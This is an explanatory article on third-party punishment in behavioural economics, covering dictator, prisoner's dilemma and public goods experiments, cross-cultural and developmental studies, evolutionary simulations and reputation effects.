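# Third-party punishment: whether uninvolved bystanders can restrain selfishness and exaggeration

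## What third-party punishment is and how games measure it

In third-party punishment, someone who was not harmed by an offence punishes the offender, usually at their own expense. Suppose two strangers each have 10 dollars, which they can keep or send to the other, and an experimenter triples whatever they send. Both agree to send their money. One does, but the other keeps his 10 dollars and also receives 30, so he ends up with 40 and his partner has nothing. A third person, called the third party or bystander, has watched this and has money of her own. She gives up 5 dollars to have the experimenter take 15 from the man who broke the agreement. She has never met either of them, lost nothing when he cheated, and receives none of the 15 dollars.

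Carpenter and Matthews (2012), in *Norm Enforcement*, retell a case from outside the laboratory in which a woman who saw a hit-and-run accident took the risk of chasing the driver and holding them until the police came. Economists were late to study such behaviour. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler discussed it briefly in 1986, but the term and the usual experiment come from two Zurich economists, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*. They were interested in social norms, which are shared standards of behaviour backed by the expectation of sanctions. They reasoned that most norms would not survive if only victims punished violations, because many violations hurt nobody in particular or hurt each person only a little.

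### What counts and what does not

Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, define punishment as paying a cost to harm others. Some researchers also count acts that cost the punisher nothing, such as refusing to help a cheat, but Raihani and Bshary exclude these because they are easy to explain with evolutionary theory. An older definition from biology also requires that the target cooperate better afterwards and that the punisher benefit. That definition is a bad fit for research on bystanders because it includes an effect that the experiments are supposed to test.

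In second-party punishment, the person who suffered the offence punishes the offender. The standard measure is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 gives up 2 dollars to take 8 from the proposer. In peer punishment, members of a group with a common project fine one another, and a shirker harms all of them. When a punisher of any kind punishes someone who behaved fairly or cooperatively, researchers call it antisocial punishment.

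Bystanders also differ from appointed authorities. Raihani and Bshary contrast early experiments in which people paid towards a sanctioning system with later ones in which they punished offenders themselves. A judge, like a bystander, has usually lost nothing by the crime, but a judge acts under a mandate and others pay for the court. A bystander can also leave the offender alone and spend the money on the victim (compensation) or on people who behaved well (reward). These options matter for measurement because people may not always prefer to punish. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that people in some circumstances would rather compensate a victim than punish the transgressor.

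A traffic warden who earns a commission on every ticket is a borderline case. She is a third party because she lost nothing when a stranger parked badly, but she profits from each fine. *Self-serving reward and punishment* (2023) separates such profit-seeking punishment from costly punishment. Both can deter, but only costly punishment is evidence that someone cares enough about a rule to give something up to enforce it. Most of the research concerns costly punishment.

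When a computer automatically fines everyone who gives less than half, it is not third-party punishment in the sense used here, because no person decides to punish or gives anything up to do so. The offender still faces the same loss, so automatic fines are a reasonable way to study how people respond to sanctions, but not whether bystanders would impose them.

### The dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

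In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a recipient, who has no say. The two usually play once and anonymously, so the dictator has no strategic reason to give. Perc and colleagues write that most dictators give half or nothing. Experimenters test bystanders by adding a third player with money of their own, who can pay to reduce the dictator's earnings depending on what the dictator gave.

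Without the promise, the opening example is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players send their 10 dollars, each ends with 30. If both keep their money, each has 10. If one sends and the other keeps, the keeper has 40 and the sender nothing. Keeping earns a player 10 dollars more whatever the other does, but when both keep, each ends up 20 dollars poorer than if both had sent. The prisoner's dilemma thus tests a norm of cooperation, while the dictator game tests a norm of fair sharing.

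The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *Conducting interactive experiments online* (Arechar, Gächter and Molleman, 2017) used a common version. Four players receive 20 points each and simultaneously decide how many to put into a group project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whether or not they contributed. Each point contributed therefore produces 1.6 points for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor.

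For simplicity, let each player contribute all 20 points or none:

| Other players who contribute | Own earnings after contributing | Own earnings after keeping | Group total after contributing | Group total after keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 92 | 80 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 | 104 | 92 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 116 | 104 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 128 | 116 |

In every row, the player who keeps the money is 12 points better off and the group is 12 points worse off. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) works through the bottom row, where four contributors earn 32 points each, but a lone free rider among three contributors earns 44 and leaves them with 24 each.

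Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give the general formula. A player with endowment *y* who contributes *g* earns

*y* − *g* + *a* × (sum of all contributions),

where *a* is the return to each player from one contributed point. Contributing one more point changes the player's own earnings by *a* − 1 and the group's by *na* − 1, where *n* is the number of players. The dilemma exists whenever *a* is below 1 and *na* above it; here the two figures are 0.4 and 1.6. The prisoner's dilemma is the special case with two players and a choice between everything and nothing, as Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Social norms and human cooperation*, point out.

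The table also lets us classify the hardest boundary case, punishment inside a public-goods group. A free rider in this game makes every other member lose 8 points, so a fellow member who fines him is a victim as well as an enforcer. Perc and colleagues conclude that such punishment may be retaliation or an impartial wish to uphold a rule, and that the game gives us no way to tell which, so we can classify it only as peer punishment.

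Carpenter and Matthews avoided this problem by running two four-person groups side by side. Free riding in one group did not affect the other's earnings, so anyone who paid to fine a member of the other group was a true bystander. Bolzen (2018) deliberately created the intermediate case in *Second-and-a-half-party versus third-party punishment*, comparing a punisher who had a material interest in the players' cooperation with one who had none.

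### What a deduction point does

A punishment stage comes after the players have made their choices and seen the results. In Arechar and colleagues' version, each player could assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. Each deduction point cost the player who assigned it 1 point and took 3 points from the target, and nobody received those 3 points. Instructions in these experiments usually avoid words like "punish" and "fine" to avoid suggesting to participants what they ought to do.

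The free rider with 44 points gained 12 by keeping his money, since he would have had 32 as a contributor. Four deduction points, which cost whoever assigns them 4 points, cancel that gain, and a fifth leaves him worse off than if he had contributed.

The price of punishment varies between experiments. In Carpenter and Matthews's experiment, each unit a punisher spent removed two from the target. In Fehr and Gächter's, each punishment point cut the target's first-stage income by a tenth, and the punisher's cost rose from 1 for one point to 30 for ten. Three points cost 4 and took 13.2 from a free rider who had 44, but only 7.2 from a contributor who had 24. Raihani and Bshary object to such schemes because the same spending takes more from defectors than from cooperators. Comparing punishment points across experiments is therefore of little use unless they are converted into money lost.

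### Why a selfish bystander never punishes

The prediction comes from reasoning backwards from the last stage. By the time a bystander can act, the dictator has already given or the players have already contributed. Each deduction point she assigns reduces her own earnings by 1 point. She gains nothing in return if the game ends there, nobody learns who she is, and she never meets the players again. A bystander who cares only about her own earnings therefore assigns no points. Players who expect this can ignore the threat, so the dictator gives nothing and the group members contribute nothing, as they would without a punishment stage.

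When the same group plays for ten rounds, a member who fines a free rider in round two may profit if the free rider then contributes more in rounds three to ten. To remove this incentive, Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups between rounds in some sessions and, in a further test, made sure that no two people met twice. Fehr and Fischbacher used anonymous, one-shot games from the start to study bystanders. They conclude in their review that a third party who pays to punish in such a game must be acting on a strong social norm.

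That goes a little further than the design allows. The design rules out a material return within the experiment, but it does not by itself separate attachment to a norm from envy of a rich dictator, or from habits formed in daily life, where others are usually watching. Carpenter and Matthews also worry that if punishing is the only thing a participant can do, taking part and punishing become almost the same thing, and people may spend more than they otherwise would. In their own experiment, bystanders also decided how much to contribute.

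The number of players can also distort comparisons between victims and bystanders. The usual second-party game has two players and the usual third-party game has three, and people punish differently when others are watching. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014) calls this an obvious confound and uses three players in both conditions.

### Asking for responses in advance

Players may seldom make the choices that a researcher wants to see bystanders react to, so many experiments use the strategy method. Before the third party learns how much the dictator gave, she states how many deduction points she would assign if he gave nothing, a tenth, and so on up to half or more. The experimenter then carries out the answer that matches the dictator's actual choice, so any of her answers may cost her real money.

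Asking players in advance how they would respond to each possible choice, an idea that goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten in 1967, can produce much more data than waiting for real choices. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game in which only 5 of 66 first movers passed the decision on to their partner, so asking in advance yielded 66 responses instead of 5. The method suits the dictator game, which has a short list of possible gifts, but is poorly suited to the public goods game, where three other players can each contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, producing 9,261 combinations.

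People may react less emotionally when they plan a response to a hypothetical insult, as the strategy method requires, than when they respond to a real one. Brandts and Charness gathered 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found one and nine gave mixed results, but punishment was substantially lower under the strategy method. In one game, 42% of responders punished a selfish choice they had actually seen, but none did when they had to decide beforehand. The punishers in these comparisons were mostly people who had been wronged themselves. Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, compared the methods with bystanders and found no significant difference, which is reassuring for the third-party results. If the strategy method does introduce a bias, the older comparisons suggest that it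 makes punishment look rarer than it is.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Researchers can measure whether bystanders punish by counting the deduction points they assign. To test whether punishment raises cooperation among the people who might be fined, researchers need to compare games that have a punishment stage with otherwise identical games that don't, since a bystander may fine many people without changing anyone's behaviour. They can determine whether the group ends up richer by adding up what everyone has left after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them.

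In the worked example, punishment can raise cooperation while lowering total earnings. Assigning four deduction points to a free rider removes 16 points from total earnings, because the punisher spends 4 and the target loses 12. Each additional full contribution adds 12 points. If the punishment gets the free rider to contribute for one round, total earnings fall by 4 points overall. If he contributes for two rounds, they rise by 8. If the punisher is an outside bystander whose spending is left out of the total, the group breaks even after one round.

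Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, found this split on a large scale, though with punishment by peers rather than bystanders. They ran public goods games with 7,100 participants under 360 sets of rules, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. In the main wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. The effect varied with the rules, from a 43% increase in efficiency to a 44% decrease. Whether players could talk to one another was the best single predictor of whether punishment raised or lowered efficiency.

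## What bystanders punish and how severely

In anonymous, one-shot games that Fehr and Fischbacher ran with students from two Zurich universities, most bystanders paid to punish an unfair division, and nearly half paid to punish a defector whose partner had cooperated. A selfish bystander would never assign a deduction point in such a game.

### Punishing an unfair division

In the dictator game, 66 students formed 22 groups of three. The dictator had 100 points and could give the recipient, who had none, anything from 0 to 50 in steps of ten. The third party had 50 points to spend on punishment at the usual rate of one for three, and she answered by the strategy method. A point was worth 0.30 Swiss francs.

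About 60% of third parties punished dictators at each gift level below 50, but they punished giving 40 much less severely than giving nothing. Dictators who gave nothing received 14 deduction points on average, which cost them 42 points, while those who gave half received almost none. On average, third parties assigned 2.8 more deduction points for every 10 points missing from an equal split. These averages include third parties who never punished. Those who did punish spent an average of about 23 of their 50 points, or roughly 7 francs, on a dictator who gave nothing.

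With only 22 third parties in the sample, the true rate among such students could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, rather than the 60% observed. The steady rise in the fines is better established, and it indicates that third parties judged dictators by how far they were from an equal split. Recipients expected this pattern and, when asked to guess the fines, predicted 3.3 deduction points for every 10 points missing from the equal split, which is not significantly different from what third parties assigned.

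### Punishing defection

Fehr and Fischbacher tested a norm of cooperation by having another 72 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of three. Two players each chose, as described earlier, whether to keep 10 points or send them to be tripled. The third party had 40 points and could punish either player or both.

| Player | Partner's choice | Third parties who punished the player | Average deduction points |
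|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperated | 45.8% | 3.35 |
| Defector | Defected | 20.8% | 0.58 |
| Cooperator | Defected | 8.3% | 0.06 |
| Cooperator | Cooperated | 4.2% | 0.08 |

The defectors in the top two rows each kept 10 points and so denied their partners 30, but third parties fined a defector almost six times as much if his partner had cooperated. Third parties enforcing a rule that everyone must always cooperate would have fined both equally. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that they were enforcing a norm of conditional cooperation, under which people owe cooperation to those who cooperate themselves. Many people play such games this way, contributing if they think others will.

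Third parties were lenient toward defectors whose partners had also defected. This leniency is odd because players in a prisoner's dilemma choose without knowing what the other will do, so such a defector may have intended to exploit his partner.

Dislike of inequality could also explain much of the difference, since a lone defector ends up 40 points ahead of his partner, while two defectors end up level. But dislike of inequality between the players cannot explain why five of the 24 third parties punished mutual defection.

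### Victims and outsiders

To compare how victims and outsiders punish, Fehr and Fischbacher divided 92 students into pairs of a dictator and a recipient. In one condition, the recipient could punish her own dictator. In the other, she could punish only the dictator of a different pair, whose choice had not affected her. In both conditions, she had 50 points to spend and knew what it was like to depend on a dictator's gift. The experimenters also arranged the pairs so that no two recipients could punish each other's dictators, since that would have let them trade favours.

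All the students played both as victims and as outsiders, but outsiders assigned 3.5 fewer deduction points if they had already played as victims. The researchers therefore based their main comparison only on the condition each student played first. It compares 24 victims with 22 different people as outsiders, so it is less direct than the design suggests.

Victims assigned 0.454 deduction points for each point a gift fell short of 50, and outsiders assigned 0.207. Someone who gave nothing instead of half therefore received about 23 more deduction points from a victim, or about 10 more from an outsider. Only the victims' deductions were large enough to make stinginess unprofitable. Outsiders were also more likely never to punish (39%, compared with 26% of victims).

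In a matching experiment with 94 students playing the prisoner's dilemma, victims again punished more than outsiders, but the difference was mostly in severity. About 67% of victims punished a defector, as did 59% of outsiders when the defector's partner had cooperated, but victims spent an average of 8.4 points on punishment and outsiders only 3.1. Most of this difference came from people who had cooperated themselves, who spent 9.2 points as victims and 3.7 as outsiders. People who had defected spent 2.7 as victims and 1.9 as outsiders, a difference that could be due to chance.

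Fehr and Fischbacher regard third parties as the better guide to what people think is right, because a victim may simply be retaliating. If a victim's punishment is the sum of norm enforcement and personal grievance, which the experiment does not test, the amount third parties punish could serve as an estimate of the norm enforcement part. That part would be a little under half of the victim's punishment in the dictator game.

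### What the pattern means for theories of social preference

Bystanders are a hard test for economists' theories of why people care about the earnings of others. Theories of pure reciprocity, such as Matthew Rabin's, assume that people repay kindness and hostility towards themselves. A third party has nothing to repay, because neither a stingy dictator nor a defector has done anything to her. These theories therefore predict no third-party punishment in either game, which is plainly wrong.

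Inequality aversion explains punishment better, though how well depends on which inequality people dislike. In Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's version, people want a fair share of the total. The third party in the dictator game has a third of the total, 50 of the 150 points, whatever the dictator gives. Spending any points on punishment would move her share away from a third, so this version also predicts no punishment.

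Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's version compares the player with each of the others separately. With three players, her satisfaction is

own earnings − (α/2) × (total amount by which others are ahead of her) − (β/2) × (total amount by which others are behind her),

where α measures how much she minds being behind and β how much she minds being ahead. Suppose the dictator gives nothing, so that he has 100 points, the third party 50 and the recipient 0. One deduction point leaves them with 97, 49 and 0. The third party has lost 1 point, but the dictator's lead over her has shrunk by 2 and her own lead over the recipient by 1. She gains α + β/2 from the smaller gaps, and she punishes if that is greater than 1. If it is, she should keep going until she and the dictator are level, which happens after 25 deduction points, when both have 25. The actual punishers averaged about 23.

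The same model predicts that victims will punish more severely than outsiders. Each point a dictator keeps puts him 2 points further ahead of his recipient, who loses that point, but only 1 point further ahead of an outsider. The observed punishment slopes, 0.454 for victims and 0.207 for outsiders, are close to that two-to-one ratio.

Two other results count against the idea that third parties punish to reduce inequality. After mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the two defectors have 25 points each and the third party has 40. Fining the defectors would only widen the gap, yet 20.8% of third parties did so. In the dictator game, some recipients could punish another pair's dictator. Those who had received a generous gift from their own dictator were less far behind the other one, so they should have punished him less if they wanted to reduce inequality. Fehr and Fischbacher found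 no sign that they did.

David Levine's theory, in which people will pay to hurt anyone whose behaviour shows him to be selfish or spiteful, is consistent with both results, since defection looks selfish even if the partner defects too. But the theory also predicts that victims and outsiders will punish a stingy gift equally, because it reveals the same character to everyone, and they did not. Bystanders who dislike both selfishness itself and being poorer than the offender would fit all of these findings, although a theory with two motives can fit many different results.

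### Differences between societies

Zurich students are a narrow sample for drawing conclusions about people in general. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reported games from 15 populations on five continents, ranging from hunter-gatherers to city workers. Twelve of the populations outside the United States played the third-party game, with 15 to 39 groups of three in each. The dictator divided a sum worth one day's local wage. The third party had half that amount and a simpler choice than in Zurich. For each possible gift, she could either pay a fifth of her money to take three times that payment from the dictator, or do nothing.

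Overall, two-thirds of third parties punished a dictator who gave nothing. The figure was about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, but over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya. In every population, people punished less often as the gift rose towards half. The population people belonged to accounted for 38.2% of the variation in how they punished. Age, sex, schooling, income, wealth and household size on their own accounted for only 11%, so differences in who took part do not explain most of the variation between societies.

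In *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies*, Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2007) compared these results with the size of the groups people live in. They measured punishment by the lowest gift that a third party would leave unpunished. Someone who punished gifts of 0 and 10% but accepted 20% would score 20, so a higher score means more punishment.

| Population | Country | Livelihood | Local group size | Lowest unpunished gift (average, % of the sum) |
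|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | Tanzania | Foraging | 33 | 5.7 |
| Shuar | Ecuador | Horticulture | 100 | 19.3 |
| Yasawa | Fiji | Horticulture | 104 | 5.0 |
| Sursurunga | Papua New Guinea | Horticulture | 215 | 10.3 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | Horticulture, foraging | 230 | 3.9 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | Horticulture, foraging | 242 | 30.7 |
| Isanga | Tanzania | Farming | 1,500 | 31.0 |
| Sanquianga | Colombia | Fishing | 1,900 | 23.9 |
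| Samburu | Kenya | Herding | 2,000 | 18.9 |
| Maragoli | Kenya | Farming | 3,067 | 33.0 |
| Gusii | Kenya | Farming | 3,580 | 41.0 |
| Accra | Ghana | Wage work | 2,000,000 | 26.2 |

The rank correlation between group size and punishment is about 0.7. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, found the same relationship among individual players after allowing for income, schooling, religion, dependence on markets and other factors. They estimate that the most common response is to punish nothing in a community of 50, and to punish every gift short of half in a community of 5,000. Both teams suggest that everyone in a small camp knows who is stingy and can refuse to help him, but reputations are harder to track among thousands of people, so something else has to deter cheats.

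The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from a dozen societies that differ in many other ways. The Au and the Shuar punish a good deal despite living in small groups. Marlowe and colleagues point out that both were at war until about 30 years earlier and suggest that war makes people enforce norms, but they proposed this after seeing the results. The treatment of Accra also matters, because Marlowe and colleagues counted the whole city, while the 2010 paper left Accra out of this analysis because its players came from small firms with an average of 44 employees.

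The two teams also disagree about whether third-party punishment is universal. Henrich and colleagues found some willingness to punish in every population, but Marlowe and colleagues argue that it is not a human universal. Part of the disagreement is about several Hadza players who, according to Marlowe and colleagues, probably misunderstood the game despite passing a comprehension test. Without them, the Hadza average falls from 5.7 to 0, which means that none of the remaining players punished anything. *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, uses ethnographic records rather than games with money.

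Populations that punished more also gave more in a dictator game without punishment. Where the smallest gift that bystanders left unpunished was 10 percentage points higher, average gifts were 1.7 to 3.1 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Henrich and colleagues see this as support for the idea that punishment and generosity evolved together. The same pattern would also appear if people in some societies held a stronger norm of equal sharing, which they both followed and enforced.

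Results from Fiji show that how much people punish is only loosely connected to how much they give. *Fairness Without Punishment* (Henrich and Henrich) describes games in two villages on Yasawa Island and among students at Emory University in Atlanta. In the Fijian third-party game, played by 30 groups of three, 33% of third parties punished a gift of nothing, compared with 55% of the students. For a gift of one-fifth, 20% of the Fijians and 30% of the students punished. Yet the villagers gave about as much as the students. The villagers' most common gift was half, although their average gift was lower with a third party present (27%) than without one (35%).

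The Zurich finding that victims punish more than outsiders also did not clearly hold among the villagers. In the ultimatum game, only 29% of them rejected an offer of nothing, while 33% of third parties paid to punish one. Henrich and Henrich warn against comparing these figures directly because punishment costs different amounts in the two games. But rejecting an offer of nothing is free, and all of the Emory students did it. Between 3% and 7% of villagers also punished dictators who gave more than half, which none of the students did.

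### How children come to punish

If societies teach different norms of punishment, children should start to follow their own society's norms at some age. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) tested this with 603 children aged 4 to 14 in *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*. The children came from the cities of Berlin, La Plata (Argentina), Phoenix (United States) and Pune (India), and from two small rural societies, the Shuar in Ecuador and the Wichí in Argentina.

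Each child learned that another child had chosen between two trays. One tray held one reward each for the chooser and a recipient, and the other held two for the chooser and none for the recipient. The child being tested had three tokens and could give one up to take one away from the chooser, a worse rate than adults usually get. Before deciding, the child watched a short video in which an adult said it was good to punish the selfish choice, good to punish the equal choice, or fine to punish either.

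Among children who saw the neutral video, a preference for punishing selfishness over sharing grew with age and was reliable by 9 or 10 in the four cities. The estimates for the Shuar and the Wichí seemed similar but were too uncertain to rely on, since they came from only 32 and 61 children. Earlier studies of American children had found the same preference at 6. House and colleagues suggest that they may have found it at a later age because children heard in the neutral video that punishing someone who shared was also fine.

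The video supporting punishment of selfishness strengthened children's preference for punishing it in La Plata, Phoenix and Pune. The video supporting punishment of sharing did not reliably weaken that preference anywhere, even though the children had to answer correctly that the adult called such punishment good. They seem to have judged the instruction by what they already believed. Neither video had an effect in Berlin, perhaps because children there were already sure that selfishness deserved punishment. The researchers did not measure how sure they were.

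Infants may have a preference of this kind long before they will give anything up for it. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, showed eight-month-olds figures on a screen and had a stone crush whichever figure the infant looked at. Across five experiments with 120 infants in total, they found that infants used their gaze to punish antisocial figures. But looking takes an infant very little effort, and children can know a norm for years before they make sacrifices for it. House and colleagues cite a study from Boston in which children of 3 and 4 thought they should give away about 43% of their stickers but gave 13%. Children did not give as much as they said they should until they were 7 or 8.

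## Why a bystander would pay to punish

Many bystanders in the Zurich games paid to punish cheats, even though they had to bear the whole cost themselves. Any improvement in a cheat's behaviour benefits the people he deals with next. Someone who cooperates but never punishes enjoys the same benefit for free, which economists call second-order free riding. If people copy whatever behaviour earns the most, or if natural selection favours it, punishers should become rarer over time, until no one is left to deter cheats.

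### What a punisher gives up

The payoff formulas in Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, make the loss easy to calculate. In this public goods game, each of *N* players contributes either 1 unit or nothing, *k* is the number who contribute, and *r* is the multiplier. Each punisher pays 0.3 per free rider to take 1 unit from him. With *d* free riders and *p* punishers, the earnings are:

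- *rk/N* − *p* for a free rider
- *rk/N* − 1 for a cooperator who never punishes
- *rk/N* − 1 − 0.3*d* for a punisher

In a group of five whose project triples contributions, this gives:

| Free riders | Punishers | Cooperators who never punish | Free rider earns | Punisher earns | Cooperator who never punishes earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 | – | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
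| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | −1.6 | 1.1 | – |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The free rider would earn 2.0 by contributing, so even one punisher makes free riding the worse choice. But the punisher earns 0.3 less than the cooperators who don't punish. If the free rider starts contributing, everyone's earnings from the project rise by 0.6, including those of the people who paid nothing towards the fine. Peer punishers at least share in the project, whereas a true bystander pays the same fee and gets no share.

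When there are no free riders, there is nobody to punish, so cooperators who would punish earn the same 2.0 as those who never do. The ones who never punish can then become more common by chance, and a free rider who turns up later may find nobody willing to fine him.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why bystanders pay to punish. Some argue that groups with punishers do better than groups without them, and others that punishers earn a good reputation. If people also punish those who fail to punish, then bystanders who do nothing lose out too. Experiments on motives address only what a punisher wants when she pays. She may enjoy punishing, but that doesn't explain why a taste that leaves her worse off has survived.

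### Strong reciprocity and competition between groups

In 2000 the economist Herbert Gintis described strong reciprocity, a disposition to cooperate and to punish people who do not, even when self-interest, kinship and the hope of returned favours cannot explain this behaviour. The usual evolutionary explanation is that strong reciprocators do worse than others in their group, but their groups prosper.

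The table's formulas show how this could work. Four punishers grouped with one free rider earn 1.1 each, while one cooperator who never punishes, grouped with four free riders, earns −0.4. Across these two groups, punishers earn more on average than cooperators who never punish, although they would earn less if both types were in the same group. The punishers' disadvantage within a group also shrinks as free riders become rare, so competition between groups doesn't have to be strong to outweigh it.

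The explanation depends on punishers living mostly with other punishers. If people move freely between groups, cooperators who never punish will join the prosperous groups and do better than the punishers there. Real cases are also hard to interpret. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that the Turkana, herders in East Africa, punish men who desert or show cowardice on raids, even without a state. This suggests that punishment can help a group fight. But when a community punishes together, each member gives up little, so the case is weaker evidence about people who punish alone. People do pay to punish alone in anonymous, one-shot games, but they may be following habits that benefit them in daily life.

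Another proposed solution is to let people leave, but it works only under fairly specific conditions. When everyone in a group free rides, a person who opts out for a small, safe income does better. Once most people have opted out, a few who cooperate can do better still. This cycle keeps breaking up populations of free riders and gives punishers repeated chances to take over. In the simulations by Song and colleagues, with an opt-out income of 1 and a project that triples contributions, the population consists of punishers 86% of the time. When each person who leaves also takes 1 unit from the project, the figure falls to 13%. If leavers instead benefit the project and the opt-out income is only 0.5, the project becomes so attractive to free riders that free riding takes over completely.

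### A simulation of punishing on a neighbour's behalf

Living near similar people can have much the same effect as belonging to a separate group. In *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, Wen, He and colleagues (2025) simulated players on a square grid to see whether it is better to punish people who cheat you or people who cheat your neighbours.

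Each player has eight neighbours, including those on the diagonals, and plays a prisoner's dilemma with each of them. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + *r* and the cooperator loses *r*, where *r* measures the temptation to defect. A player either cooperates or defects, and either punishes defectors or does not, so there are four types.

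With direct punishment, a punisher fines defectors among its eight immediate neighbours. With indirect punishment, it fines only defectors among the 16 players two steps away, who have cheated the punisher's neighbours but not the punisher. Each fine costs the punisher *γ* and the defector *β*.

After adding up a randomly chosen player's earnings, the program compares them with those of a random immediate neighbour. The player copies the neighbour's type with probability

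1 / (1 + exp[10 × (own earnings − neighbour's earnings)]).

A player has about an 88% chance of copying a neighbour who earns 0.2 more, and about a 12% chance of copying one who earns 0.2 less. Each simulation started with randomly assigned types on a grid of 10,000 to 160,000 players and ran for more than 100,000 rounds. The results are averages over at least 50 runs.

When *r* is 0.2, cooperation disappears if nobody can punish. With a fine of 0.2, indirect punishment produces more cooperation than direct punishment if each fine costs the punisher less than 0.04, and it eliminates defection if the cost is below 0.02. But cooperation collapses under indirect punishment once the cost passes 0.1, while it survives under direct punishment up to a cost of 0.15.

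The reason is partly geometric. Where a block of punishers meets a block of defectors along a straight border, a defector on the border has three punishers next to him and seven two steps away, so indirect punishment fines him 1.4 instead of 0.6. A punisher on the border likewise fines seven defectors instead of three. If each fine costs her 0.01, she pays 0.07 instead of 0.03, which hardly matters. If each fine costs 0.11, she pays 0.77 instead of 0.33, and punishers further back from the border have to pay as well.

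Larger fines do not always help. With the cost held at 0.03, indirect punishment can establish cooperation at a fine of 0.1, while direct punishment needs a fine above 0.12. But as the fine rises further, cooperators who never punish gradually replace the indirect punishers, and cooperation breaks down, returning only when the fine exceeds 0.58. Eliminating defection takes a fine of 0.66 with indirect punishment, but only 0.26 with direct punishment.

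Indirect punishment is therefore better only when both the cost and the fine are low. In laboratory experiments, punishers usually pay one unit to take away three. At that rate a fine of 0.2 would cost 0.067, which is too much for indirect punishment to have an advantage. The simulation shows that third-party punishment can spread among players who copy successful neighbours. But players in it always keep the same neighbours, and none of them changes their behaviour out of fear of a fine. Fines work only by making defectors poorer, so that others are less likely to copy them.

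### Being seen to punish

If punishers benefit from a good reputation, people should punish more when others are watching. Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, tested this with students at the University of Pennsylvania.

In the main experiment, 87 third parties each received 10 dollars and learned about a real game played earlier that day. One player had cooperated, and the other had then defected, taking 30 dollars and leaving his partner with nothing. Mutual cooperation would have given them 25 dollars each. Each dollar a third party spent on punishment deducted 3 dollars from the defector, who actually lost the average of all the third parties' deductions.

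Some third parties put their decision in a sealed envelope and dropped it through a slot, so not even the experimenter could tell who had paid what. Others knew an experimenter would count the money in front of them. The rest knew they would have to stand up and announce their decision to everyone in the session.

| Who would know | Third parties | Share who punished | Average spent | Average taken from the defector |
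|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31 | 42% | $1.06 | $3.18 |
| The experimenter | 26 | 65% | $2.54 | $7.62 |
| Experimenters and other participants | 30 | 67% | $3.17 | $9.51 |

The defector had gained 5 dollars by defecting, so he would still have come out ahead after anonymous punishment, but not after punishment in front of an audience. A single observer produced most of the increase in punishment, and the further increase with a full room could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment with 43 third parties also suggested that people punish more when they are observed, although the difference was clear only in how many people spent more than half of their money.

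No participant said they had punished because someone was watching. But at least one person who had to announce the outcome in public lied about it, which suggests that people cared what others in the room thought. Kurzban and colleagues compare their results with a 1995 study by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, in which anonymity made little difference to how victims punished unfair offers. Victims seem to punish whether or not anyone is watching, but an audience matters a good deal to bystanders.

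Reputation cannot explain all punishment by bystanders, since 42% of people punished when nobody could know. We also cannot tell from an audience effect whether punishers want observers to trust them or simply want to avoid looking selfish.

One theory of what they gain is costly signalling, in which an expensive act is convincing because only some people can afford it. Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand applied it to bystanders in 2016, in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*. The argument runs as follows:

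1. People want trustworthy partners, but cannot see directly who is trustworthy.
2. Being trustworthy pays better for some people than for others. Someone who will deal with the same neighbours for years has more to gain from it than someone passing through.
3. The same circumstances make punishing cheaper on balance, because a long-term resident may later benefit from a victim's gratitude or from better behaviour around her.
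4. Suppose that being chosen as a partner is worth 5 points, and that punishing costs a trustworthy person 3 points on balance but an untrustworthy person 7. The trustworthy person gains 2 points by punishing in order to be chosen, and the untrustworthy one would lose 2.
5. Only trustworthy people then punish, so observers are right to trust them, and their trust is what makes punishing worthwhile.

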